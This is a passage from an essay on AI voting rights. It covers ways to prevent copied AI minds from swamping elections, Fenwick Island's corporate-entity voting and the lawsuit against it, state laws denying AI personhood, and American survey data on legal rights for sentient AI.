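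A waiting period would stop anyone from creating AI voters the week before an election. The law would have to count calendar years, since an AI running a thousand times faster than a human could live through 18 subjective years in less than a week. It would also have to require the AI to be running, or owners could store copies on a disk until they turned 18. Even then, the wait would only postpone the problem. An AI population that began with one member and doubled every year would pass 10,000 in its 14th year, and those AIs could outvote the town 18 years later, in the 32nd year. Developers might also delete most AIs before they turned 18. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to lead developers to replace older minds with newer editions, which would leave a population of adult minds that rarely reached voting age.

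Refusing all AIs the vote is the simplest rule, and it wrongs nobody if no AI meets the two conditions. But if millions of AIs did meet them, the town would be taxing and punishing beings who had no say. Shulman and Bostrom advise anyone who wants to defend special privileges for humans to look first at how people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans.

Bostrom and Shulman also identify a problem that none of these rules solves. Even without making exact copies, a manufacturer could design 10,001 minds with separate lineages and different personalities, all certain to support the same cause. They argue that once someone can do this, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. The agency condition might exclude an AI that could not change its mind about politics. But many human voters never change theirs, and an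 official would find it hard to distinguish a mind that cannot reconsider from one that can but has not yet been persuaded.

Of these remedies, only regulating the creation of minds seems to me consistent with equal voting, because every mind that exists can then have a full vote.

 

The town might issue 50 permits a year, for example, or require makers to post a bond for the upkeep of each new mind. Shulman and Bostrom think humans would accept similar limits on themselves if a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes.

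Someone would eventually make copies without a permit. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of such copies, to remove the incentive to make them. This would probably work, but it would penalise the copy for something its maker did. Similarly, under China's one-child policy, many children whose parents had broken the rules were not officially registered and had trouble getting into school.

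Shulman and Bostrom also consider filling the world with digital minds that want to protect human rights and property, so that humans could be safe even as a small minority. But this is the same trick the manufacturer uses, applied to a cause that humans like. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether there is something wrong with engineering a mind's preferences to secure its consent, and compare it to engineering human children's genes for the same purpose.

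### Towns where companies vote

Corporations are legal persons, and WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’* reports that Delaware has 2.1 million registered, more than twice its human population. In most places they cannot vote. But according to Spotlight Delaware (2025), Fenwick Island is one of five Delaware towns that extend the vote to owners of companies, trusts and partnerships with property there.

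Fenwick Island is a beach town with about 400 full-time residents and 800 properties. It has let non-resident owners vote since 1953, and in 2008 the state legislature amended its charter to extend this right to "artificial entities". By October 2025, 214 of these entities had registered, making up about 12% of the town's voters. In the 2024 election they cast 109 votes, about 23% of the total.

The ACLU of Delaware sued the town of Fenwick Island in December 2025, arguing that votes by entities dilute the votes of humans and so violate the state constitution, which requires elections to be "free and equal". The judge dismissed the case in May 2026 (Karsnitz, 2026, *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island*). He found that no human had lost a vote and that each human's ballot counted exactly as much as each entity's. He ruled only that the ACLU had not met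 the heavy burden of showing that the town's charter was unconstitutional, and did not decide whether the constitution required or forbade entity voting in general. WHYY reports that he called visions of "even HAL controlling a small town", a reference to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, frightening and the stuff of science fiction.

The charter's principle of "one person/entity, one vote" makes ballots equal, but it does not limit how many voters one person can create. The town of 10,001 copies would satisfy it. Bernstein, Beehler and Silberglied (2026) point out in *Appellant's Opening Brief* that the charter sets no limit on how many entities may vote through one piece of property and no minimum share that each must own. An owner could apparently divide a beach house among several companies, as the British landowners divided their estates. They do not say that anyone has done this,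 but they note that in recent close elections the entities cast more votes than the margin of victory.

The mayor, Natalie Magdeburger, told WHYY that most of the entities are family trusts that hold title to houses, and that an owner who pays taxes and must obey the town's ordinances should have a say. In effect, she was appealing to both the all-affected and the all-subjected principles. Her argument is convincing for the family behind the trust, who could have voted if they had owned the house in their own names. But it does not show that the trust itself has a claim to a vote, because a trust cannot suffer from a bad council.

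The charter also requires a US citizen aged at least 18, with a notarised power of attorney, to cast the entity's ballot. The entity is therefore not a political agent in its own right, and its vote depends on people's judgment. But the provisions that Karsnitz quotes do not specify who must decide how the entity votes. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that an algorithm could control a company with no human in charge. If he is right, to vote, HAL might need only a Delaware company, a share in a beach house and an adult citizen willing to cast its ballot, much as Victor Miller offered to sign papers for VIC.

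The City of London, the financial district, gives businesses a say in a way that is harder to exploit. A firm appoints some of its workers as voters, and the number depends on how many it employs. A firm with 500 workers can appoint 19. Splitting a firm in two may add a few voters, but they must still be real workers, and each votes in secret. A similar rule for AI would tie votes to something that owners cannot copy.

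Fenwick Island cancelled its August 2026 election because too few people wanted to stand. The state Supreme Court heard the appeal in September. According to the ACLU of Delaware, the court paused the case on 13 November to give the legislature time to consider House Bill 430. *Delaware Supreme Court pauses appeal on corporations voting* (Bouthier, 2026) also reports the delay. The historian Dael Norwood said in Bloomberg Government's *Science Fiction Come to Life?* that Karsnitz's opinion "said the quiet part out loud" about the connection between Delaware's corporate business and its corporate voters.

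### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have decided in advance that AI cannot be a legal person. Idaho passed a law in 2022 under which AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah prohibited its public bodies from recognising various things as legal persons, including AI, plants, weather and bodies of water.

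These laws do little to keep AI out of elections, because voters already have to be citizens. Legal personality is also not enough for a vote. Companies are legal persons, but they cannot vote nearly anywhere except in a few Delaware towns. Citizenship might not be enough either. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, but Saudi citizens do not elect their national government, so the robot gained no vote for it.

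Liability is a better reason for the laws against AI personhood. If an AI were a legal person, a company might argue that the AI should pay for the harm it caused instead of the company, but the AI might own nothing. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept an AI judge once AIs could be defendants, but someone injured by a machine would rather sue a defendant with money. A legislature could address this problem more narrowly by making developers liable whatever the AI's legal status.

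Lawmakers can repeal a ban if they later conclude that some AIs deserve legal protection. The larger danger is that people will treat the ban as evidence about what AI is. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient. A legislature can decide which beings may own property or sue, but it cannot make a being unable to suffer. If an AI were sentient, it could still be harmed under the ban but would have lost its means of complaining.

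### What Americans think of rights for sentient AI

Surveys suggest that most Americans would not want a sentient AI to be a legal person. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults about AI that can feel pleasure or pain and about eight other groups, including companies, animals and people who will live in the far future. About a third of participants would give sentient AI legal personality in at least some cases, the lowest figure for any group. But when participants rated how much the law should protect each group, only companies ranked below sentient AI.

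People were more willing to grant legal personality to a company than to an AI that can feel pain, but they wanted to protect the AI more. These views are consistent if people see legal personality as a useful tool for doing business and protection as something owed to beings that can suffer. The views also fit the distinction between a patient, whose interests others should consider, and a voter.

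In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues (2025) report surveys of a total of 3,500 American adults from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69% supported a ban on it. Children and foreign visitors have legal rights but cannot vote, so support for legal rights need not extend to voting.

Someone can hold both views, because the fact that a being would have rights once it existed may be a good reason not to create it. Such a ban would be the strictest way to regulate the creation of AIs, and a town without sentient AIs would not have to decide how to count their copies. But the ban would work only if developers could tell which systems were sentient, and in 2023 one in five Americans thought some already were.
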